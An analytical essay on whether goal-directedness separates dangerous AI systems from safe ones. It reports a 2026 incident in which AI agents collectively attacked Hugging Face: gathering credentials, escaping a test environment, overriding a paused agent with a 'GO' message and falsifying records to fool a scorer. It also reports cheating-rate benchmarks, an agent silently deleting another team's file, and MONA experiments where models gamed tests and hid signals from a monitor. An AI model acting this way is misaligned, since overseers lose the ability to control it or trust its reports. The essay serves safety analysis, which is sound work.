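Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as devotion to an assigned task. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and instead gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the pursuit of instrumental subgoals, except that the benefit went to others. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, emphasises the agents' willingness to make sacrifices. Several volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts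 but would teach the group something about the scorer, and some of their runs ended early as a result. Other agents recruited and pressured the volunteers.

An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to volunteer unless it already expected to fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had nothing to lose, but this explains only why those agents risked little by volunteering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also had a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, the same training may have made agents inclined to help, without any of them having worked out that cooperation served its interests.

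The agents' goals could also change quickly. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had received permission. A system protecting its own goal should have been harder to redirect. Agents seem to have adopted the goal when they read the messages, and it existed mostly there, as the goal of reaching Lisbon existed in the scaffold's file.

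Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, and that agents realised the activity was unethical and outside their task. Others read the same messages and left. One agent asked the group to approve an email to the owner of a dataset, and another told it not to send one. Some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Goals explain what the participants were doing, but they don't obviously explain why one agent joined and another refused.

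"A task pursued too far" therefore describes the start of the attack better than its later stages. The agents started with impossible assignments and a shared interest in passing. Together they developed a project that nobody had assigned, and some gave up their own assignments for it. There is much less evidence that they wanted anything beyond the test. Many wanted to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. Wherever the agents explained why, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They also had a motive to hide things from people, but they don't seem to have given it much thought.

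An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. If researchers convinced similar agents that the scorer would accept the answers they already had, agents interested only in passing should submit them and stop, while agents that had come to value the group's access for its own sake should continue. Applying Kenton and colleagues' definition requires this kind of test, because the definition depends on how a system's choices would change if those choices had different effects.

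Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Cotra, similarly alarmed, judges the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. But whether they would try depends on the motives in dispute here, and Cotra herself says that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game.

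### Agents that cheat and agents that don't

AI agents cheat at quite different rates, which we wouldn't expect if being an agent were enough to produce such behaviour. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

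OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates vary widely even among Google's models.

Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent told to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. It may have pursued free space regardless of the harm, or it may have failed to check who needed the file. We can't tell which from one run. The industrial accidents that Hägele and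 colleagues expect could therefore be counted in the same percentage as deliberate deception.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

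The models' cheating also shifted from searching the web for published solutions toward probing the systems that ran the test. We would expect this if they were trying to pass by whatever route remained, as Arbital warned about systems that reason by consequences. But the instructions specifically forbade searching the web for solutions, so models that obeyed that rule and overlooked the others would produce a similar shift. The evidence for goal pursuit would be stronger if the same model probed more often after losing web access.

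The same model can behave very differently depending on how people deploy it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while attempting the cybersecurity tasks. The break-in rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT's users get. The model was an agent with a difficult task in both cases. This result makes the low scores in Gray Swan's tracker encouraging, but it also means that a model with a low score on ordinary tasks could behave much worse in an unusual setting.

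### Do models have stable preferences?

An agent can pursue a goal for a few days because it keeps encountering that goal in its instructions and in what its colleagues say. Several arguments about AI danger depend on the model having more durable preferences of its own, which reappear wherever it runs.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions fitted larger models better, and those models' preferences were less often circular, meaning they less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of the resulting values were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value human lives differently depending on the country people lived in.

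One reason for doubt is that models' answers to survey questions about values can shift with details of presentation that should make no difference, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). A method that forces a choice between two outcomes also has trouble detecting what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would have to choose one, and a utility function fitted to her answer would show a preference that she doesn't have.

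The Hot Mess study adds a small piece of evidence on the sceptical side. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, its response differed in nearly every attempt. On questions of this type, answers varied more when models reasoned for longer. These questions have no definable correct answer, so the researchers could measure variation but not bias. Answers that differ in wording or in the reasons they give may also still express the same preference.

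These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can have a steady average tendency across thousands of forced choices and still give scattered answers to any one open question. For safety, we would most like to know whether the tendency affects what an agent does when acting on it means giving up something else, and neither kind of question tests that directly.

### What the line predicted

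Someone who knew only that the Hugging Face agents were goal-directed, highly capable and stuck could have predicted that they would look for ways around the restrictions, gather access that might be useful later and hide evidence that could stop them from passing. The arguments about instrumental subgoals anticipated all of this years before anyone could build such agents. A chatbot given the same impossible question would have answered wrongly or said it couldn't answer. But it had no means of doing anything worse, so a line based on access to tools would have separated the chatbot from the agents as well as one based on goal-directedness.

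If the same arguments are right, a system will protect its own existence and resist changes to its goals. Agents that sacrificed their runs and took orders from strangers did neither. The prediction holds if we attribute the goal to the group, which did preserve its notes, recruit new members and rebuild its means of communication. But nobody designed the group or knew in advance that it would form, so a regulator who classified individual systems beforehand would not have assessed it.

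The line also doesn't predict how often agents will misbehave. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same side, along with the agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that read the messages but did not join in. A finer scale of goal-directedness might separate some of these cases, since the most persistent agents caused most of the trouble. But developers also value such models for their persistence, which gets an agent through a long proof or a difficult repair. OpenAI's response largely preserves that persistence. The company is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising that a task is impossible and then asking for help or stopping. An agent that learned this well would still get around ordinary obstacles, and would count as goal-directed by nearly every definition researchers have proposed.

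## What dangers remain when a system has no goals of its own?

A system without goals could still do a lot of damage, even though it would not have kept attacking Hugging Face for days. Its forecasts can change the events they describe, people with bad intentions can use it, and it can mislead those who rely on it. A society that bases more and more decisions on such systems could also lose control of its own direction.

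People who defend the dividing line can accept all this. They reply that a capable system working against people will hide what it is doing and get around attempts to stop it, whereas people can notice and correct a harm with no goal behind it because nothing is trying to hide or preserve it. How much this difference matters depends on how bad the harm could get before anyone corrects it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

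### Forecasts that make themselves true

A financially sound bank can collapse if enough customers believe it is going bankrupt and withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026) uses this example in *Why do we need social singularity?* to explain what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose an AI predictor publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 30%, customers mostly stay calm and a run happens 5% of the time. If the forecast is 30% or higher, they panic and a run happens 90% of the time. We can score each forecast by its average squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so lower scores are better.

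| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

Forecasts of 5% and 90% are both accurate, because runs happen as often as predicted whichever one is published. Accuracy in this sense gives no reason to choose between them, although a run is 18 times as likely after the 90% forecast. The 5% forecast has the lower squared error, but only because calm is more predictable than panic in this example. If panic led to a run 99% of the time, a forecast of 99% would have the lower error, at 0.0099, and training that rewarded low error after publication would favour publishing the forecast that starts the panic.

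*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its own predictions produce. Developers often retrain a model on recent data, which can lead to a stable model that isn't a good one. If the bank's predictor starts by forecasting a 40% chance of a run, runs follow 90% of the time. The retrained model then predicts 90%, and each later round confirms it. If it had started at 20%, it would have settled at 5%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the model with the largest error.

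In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a predictor reduces its error by fitting the world better, from steering, where it does so by making the world fit its predictions. Steering can reward exaggeration. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 70%, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The honest forecast is 72.2%, because publishing it makes the chance 72.2%. But an exaggerated forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average error (0.2000 against 0.2006), because it raises the chance to 72.5% and makes the result a little more predictable. Forecasters usually use "strictly proper" scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts don't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every such rule can reward a dishonest forecast when forecasts do affect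 events.

This kind of harm is hard to notice. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient method can always find forecasts that pass standard tests of accuracy, however they affect events. He warns that people might conclude that the predictor was very good and wasn't influencing anything. If bank runs followed nine out of ten forecasts that gave them a 90% chance, an observer would probably blame the banks rather than the forecasts.

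The defenders' reply is therefore less convincing about noticing the problem than about correcting it. Regulators could detect self-fulfilling forecasts of bank failure by withholding some forecasts at random and comparing the outcomes, and could then stop publishing them. Most bank failures are also recoverable. A war caused by a self-fulfilling forecast might not be, and nobody could safely withhold war forecasts at random to test for the effect.

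### Two ways to choose a forecast

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to stop an oracle from having a reason to manipulate its readers when it does have a goal, which is to get as much reward as possible. Before anyone reads an answer, a random process occasionally hides it permanently. When an answer is hidden, software waits for the predicted event and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people see its answer. Readers therefore can't affect its reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

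Such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If customers who see no forecast stay calm, it predicts a 5% chance of a run on the bank. That forecast happens to remain correct after publication, but many others don't. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 10 earned 13 if the forecast was 10. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

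An error like this can be useful in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want forecasts that lead us to prevent what they predict. The method has other drawbacks. It works only for questions whose answers software can check, and when it hides an answer, users must do without one. If they asked a second oracle instead, the first would be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer.

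Bengio and colleagues take a different approach with Scientist AI, whose training never rewards a forecast for its effects. The predictor estimates how likely an event would be after each possible forecast, and the scaffold looks for a forecast that would still be correct once published. In the bank example, both 5% and 90% would meet this condition, so the scaffold would choose between them by its written criteria.

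Sometimes no forecast would remain correct once published. Suppose regulators step in whenever the forecast is 30% or higher, so that runs happen 5% of the time after a forecast that high and 90% of the time after a lower one. The scaffold can then publish the forecast with the smallest error. A forecast of 30% is off by 25 percentage points and one of 29% is off by 61, so the scaffold publishes 30% and the regulators prevent most runs.

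This is a good solution if the predictor knows how people will react. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small cases in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data, but a financial panic may not resemble those cases. Developers who skip this step could get either forecast, depending on where their model started.

### People who bring their own goals

A predictor without goals can work just as well for someone with terrible goals. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how someone could persuade Bob to vote for Alice by building a good model of Bob's behaviour and then searching for whatever would change his vote. The model only needs to predict Bob accurately, so a criminal could use the same method to find the message most likely to make Bob hand over his savings.

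People already misuse AI in simpler ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes well-documented cases of people using AI to make intimate images without consent and to produce content for scams, fraud and blackmail. Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI in cyberattacks. A model can write a fraudulent email or fake a photograph without any goal of its own.

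The most serious concern is biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This is weaker than the evidence for fraud, because the companies only failed to rule out the risk. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* adds that a malicious expert would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not a general system.

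A system without goals has no reason of its own to conceal what its users ask, so a company that controls access can keep records and refuse dangerous requests. But people who misuse it do have reasons to hide, and they can disguise their questions, split a project between several accounts, or run a downloaded model on their own computers. The argument that such misuse can be controlled holds reasonably well for fraud, because victims complain and banks can block payments, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that systematic data on how common these harms are is still limited. The argument is much weaker for an engineered disease, which people might notice only after it had spread. In that case, a system without goals could contribute to a catastrophe as large as many of those feared from a misaligned one.

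### Flattery and plain error

Language models often flatter users by agreeing too readily or praising bad ideas. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can harm psychologically vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. For example, a model might encourage someone who believes his neighbours are poisoning him and plans to confront them.

Bengio and colleagues treat flattery as misalignment, and trace such problems partly to goals that models learn from training on people's approval. But a model could also flatter out of habit, having learned to agree whenever a user sounds confident. We could test which explanation is right by having users say that agreement annoys them. A system seeking approval should start to argue, while one acting only from habit would keep agreeing.

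Flattery is easy to detect whether or not a model has goals of its own. Developers can ask it the same question many times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and see whether the answer changes. But they may have less incentive to correct flattery, because users often like it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) includes a scenario in which companies sell increasingly flattering assistants because customers want them. Flattery can severely harm an individual, but it would have to distort many people's decisions at once to become catastrophic.

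A system can also be honest and wrong. Suppose hospitals use one predictor to check scans from a million people, 5,000 of whom have a tumour. If it misses 2% of the tumours, 100 people go undiagnosed. Radiologists might miss just as many, but different radiologists would tend to miss different tumours, so a second reader would catch some. A second copy of the predictor would probably miss the same ones. High average ability doesn't rule out such gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found early in 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image.

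The defenders' reply is strongest for errors like these. Hospitals can compare the predictions with later diagnoses, and the predictor won't try to stop them from finding or fixing the mistakes. The reply fails when a decision removes the evidence. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the lender instead charges a high interest rate, the rate may cause the borrower to default and make a mistaken forecast look right, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. The reply also fails when a single mistake could be disastrous. A false warning of a missile attack could start a war before anyone had time to check it.

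### Losing influence without an opponent

Christiano's larger concern is that AI will make some goals much easier to achieve than others. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime or raising reported life satisfaction, but much less well for preventing crime or helping people live good lives.

An honest predictor could help an institution improve a measure without improving what it is meant to track. Suppose a police department asks the predictor about two policies. It correctly forecasts that more patrols would prevent 1,000 burglaries and reduce reported crime by 5%, while a longer, more confusing reporting form would prevent no burglaries but reduce reported crime by 15%. The department chooses the form because its budget depends on lowering reported crime.

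Christiano expects that people will at first recognise such problems and choose better measures. But as the economy becomes more complex, they will need AI to judge whether the new measures work, and they will have to judge that AI by some measure too. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

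Christiano's systems do have some goals, since he describes millions of them pursuing simple ones, but none has to seek power over people for the danger to arise. In the police example, the goal belongs to the department, so replacing an AI agent with a predictor wouldn't remove it.

The best-known version of this concern is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. As Jedlička summarises it, AI replaces people in jobs and economic decisions, produces more and more of their culture, and runs an effective government in which they barely participate. Governments now have reason to look after people partly because they depend on citizens' work. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Institutions then drift away from human interests, and the change becomes practically irreversible.

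*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the conclusion that everyone would lose power. People would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income even if nobody earned wages. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would choose what to consume. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.

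According to this critique, the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is well aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it isn't very reassuring about AI without goals, because a small group could use obedient predictors to rule permanently over everyone else, which Grey and Segerie would count as an existential catastrophe.

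In the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that good advisers might not be enough. If several local governments were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it or compete to make binding threats first. The co-author wasn't certain, and said the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

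The critic also gives the defenders' reply, which is that an AI takeover might become apparent only when it was too late to stop, while a gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Jedlička similarly complains that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out how people would probably resist. He expects serious social conflict, so correction might not be peaceful.

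The reply is persuasive for the early stages, when voters can still change the police department's budget rules. It weakens as institutions get better at improving the figures people use to judge them, because falling reported crime looks like success. Correcting the problem also takes political and economic influence, which most people would be losing. If that influence passed to a small group, the people best able to reverse the change would be those who had gained from it.

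## Would another distinction sort systems better?

Sorting systems by whether they have goals misclassifies some of them. A Go engine is harmless even though it pursues a goal. A predictor that helps someone engineer a disease could contribute to a catastrophe, yet it may have no goals. Some researchers therefore look for finer distinctions among goal-directed systems. Others, along with most lawmakers, instead classify systems by what they can do, what they can access, or how much computation went into them.

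### Why the Go engine is harmless

AlphaGo's goal concerns only the board and ends with the game, and it can only make legal moves. Its designers could also state exactly what they wanted. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a brilliant move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a baffling move can be very good in Go because the reward is perfectly specified. If the reward only roughly matched what the designers wanted, a baffling move that scored well could be a discovery or could exploit the mismatch, and people might not be able to tell which.

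Most goals that people give to AI agents lack some of these limits. Suppose a hospital's heating agent has the goal of keeping this month's energy bill below €100,000. The goal has an end date and a reachable target, so it gives the agent much less reason to gather power than "keep our bills as low as possible" would. But if locking staff out of the thermostats would raise the chance of meeting the target from 98% to 99.5%, the agent still has a reason to do it, the same one the scaffold had for locking out the website's engineers.

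The hospital could also give the agent a goal about how it saves energy. If that goal is to minimise how often anyone overrides the staff, the agent might override them once today to prevent two overrides tomorrow. Forbidding the agent from ever overriding the staff would prevent this, but as Arbital warned about forbidding particular actions, the agent might then leave the thermostats alone and turn down the boiler.

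Another distinction is between goals that people assign and goals that a system picks up in training. The hospital's managers can read and change an instruction they typed, which they can't do with a goal encoded in the weights. But people can assign terrible goals, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started with assigned tasks and moved on to a project nobody had assigned.

Whether a system accepts correction may matter more than any of these, because people can repair mistakes in the goal of a system that does. They still have to notice the mistakes in time, and the system has to accept corrections only from the right people. The Hugging Face agent that paused and then resumed when another agent posted "GO" was easy to redirect, but that didn't make it safe. Whether a system accepts correction is also hard to test, since it might accept every practice shutdown and resist only one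 that would set back its goal.

### Training without later rewards

MONA is a training method from Google DeepMind that changes the kind of goal pursuit an agent learns. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards strengthen the earlier steps that led to them. With MONA, each step gets credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

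- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues studied reward hacking that takes several steps. In their first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. For example, if the problem is to recognise prime numbers, ten tests that all use primes are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

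Suppose a model writes a set of tests and then a program to pass them. An easy set and a more varied set both score 0.9, but the program then passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the varied ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.9 for the easy set and 1.5 for the varied one, so it favours the easy tests. MONA trains the first step using only the 0.9 that either set earns, so it gives the model no incentive to write easier tests.

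The results fitted this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both models received the same feedback, and the only difference was whether rewards for the second step affected the first.

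The second experiment involved loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with the same finances, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". The second model rarely objected. Changing only the nationalities made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much less accurate but did not affect the MONA model's decisions. The MONA model's accuracy was about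 the best possible without using nationality.

The first model did hide nationality in its tone, but evading the monitor may not have been the reason. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

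The third experiment used a simple program on a grid, where longer plans were easier to study. The program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the program could block its view and then score with both boxes. Programs that accounted for rewards many steps ahead learned to do this, while the MONA version pushed in one box and stopped. Programs that looked an intermediate distance ahead could also do the task without cheating, even when the overseer's estimates were inaccurate. Developers can therefore adjust how far ahead training looks instead of choosing between extremes.

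### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to discover Move 37, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training. That is a serious drawback where the reward is trustworthy, as it is in Go and in mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A strange proof is as good as a familiar one if every step is valid. The loss is easier to accept where success is hard to define, as it is for an agent that manages a business.

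The approval must also not depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what an unchanging copy of the decision-making model did with each rewritten application, and the hidden signals came back. A similar problem could arise if the overseer consulted a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each step will turn out. Some traders might spot the hidden nationality, realise that it would lead to a high score and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why traders favoured it.

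MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. A model can still flatter a user in a single reply, or write a program that recognises the test questions and outputs stored answers. It also has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current step. If other training has given the model a goal of its own, MONA won't necessarily remove that goal.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems because they thought developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack, a multi-step attempt to fool a scorer, strengthens the case for such methods. A system trained with MONA may still be goal-directed, since it can learn to get around any obstacle in a way the overseer considers useful. But people should be able to follow its plans, and sorting systems only by whether they have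 goals ignores that difference.

### Ability, access and time

Developers' own safety rules already depend heavily on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. To test for that ability, evaluators could have novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. This test would detect a dangerous predictor even if it had no goals.

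General ability is hard to measure, however. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores are related to ability but can misrepresent it. Tests of specific abilities avoid some of this problem because they need only a pass mark. But they still depend on the system doing its best, so a system with a reason to hide an ability could appear harmless.

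A system's access is easier to check than its goal-directedness, because an inspector can read its list of permissions. Access also affects risk. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades is less worrying than the same model with permission to make them. But the list shows only what a system is supposed to reach, and some systems reach more. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of a test environment they were supposed to stay inside.

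How long a system works unsupervised is, on its own, a poor guide to its risk. A thermostat can run for years without anyone checking it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of factory robots, which are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making. Unsupervised time matters more when a system can use it to try something new.

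### Profiles instead of lines

If no single criterion is enough, we could combine several. Like Ngo with his six traits and Bengio's group with its three parts of agency, Chan and colleagues don't treat agency as a single yes-or-no property. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
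- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the person may never learn why it left a paper out. They say that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it. They use the word to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do.

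*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) turns a similar idea into a profile that scores a system from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is how far the system can act without direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system with a minor effect on the physical world scores 3 for efficacy, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the system generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

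| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles show why AlphaGo is harmless. It has the same autonomy as Claude with tools, but it can affect only a game. The profiles also distinguish goal complexity from goal-directedness. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity because it can handle more complicated requests, although it pursues nothing as persistently as AlphaGo pursues a win.

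Each score also helps determine which safeguard a system needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic reviews for systems with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system for highly autonomous ones. Evaluators can compare outputs with instructions when the goals are simple, but when they are complex, people may need help from other AI systems or a way to examine the system's internal reasoning. A single total would hide these differences, as the average does on Chiappetta and Mahari's scale. The car totals 14 and Claude 13, but the car needs road tests, while Claude needs checks across many kinds of work.

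The profiles are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that researchers still have to work out how to measure the four dimensions consistently. They also recommend reassessing systems regularly, because a profile can change when a developer adds tools or memory to the same model. None of the four scores measures whether a system accepts correction or respects limits, so two agents with identical profiles could cheat at very different rates.

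### What laws count

The European Union's AI Act mentions objectives in its definition of an AI system, but the definition separates AI from ordinary software and does little to identify which AI is dangerous. It defines an AI system partly as one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. According to an explanatory passage, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is close to what researchers mean by misalignment. But the outputs include predictions, so the definition covers predictors as well as agents. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission put a traditional chess program outside the definition, although the program searches for winning moves.

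The act has a "systemic risk" category for the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also place a model in this category based on other criteria that together resemble a profile, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

California's SB 53 borrows the phrase about objectives but applies only to "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this substantially increases the risk of catastrophe. The arguments about goals predict this behaviour, but a developer can report it without deciding whether the model had a goal. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal testing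 programme, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill counts scheming as an incident and defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods.

Computation appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, and a model can't change it by underperforming on a test. But it is becoming a worse guide to ability because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched next year by an equally capable one that needs about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. Computation may therefore be more useful for finding the companies that regulators should examine than for deciding which of their models are dangerous.

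### A ban based on what could come next

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sorts systems mainly by ability. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if nobody has shown that it wants to.

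The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is about getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason objects that the sponsors say today's models can do both, so the bill would outlaw systems that people already use.

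The traits are less useful for sorting current systems because the leading models would all be on the same side. The sponsors may not see this as a defect, since they want to pause advanced AI development. The research trait could also cover a predictor that greatly sped up AI research while people ran every experiment.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when Cappelletti (2026) reported on it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In November, Casar proposed a narrower ban, on AI that repeatedly builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. According to *Reason*, the original bill uses the term for this, "recursive self-improvement", only once and never defines it.

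### Four systems under each criterion

Different criteria sort the route planner, Go engine, language model and coding agent differently. In this table, the coding agent uses the same language model as the system that only answers questions.

| Criterion | Route planner | Go engine | Language model that answers questions | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed? | No, it doesn't try to get drivers home | Strongly, within the game | Not by itself | Usually, during its task |
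| Reach of the goal | None | The end of the game | None | The task, or further if limits fail |
| Limits on method | Its code | The rules of Go | Its training and instructions | Its training, instructions and permissions |
| Who sets the goal? | The driver chooses a destination | Its designers | The user chooses a question | The user, though training may add others |
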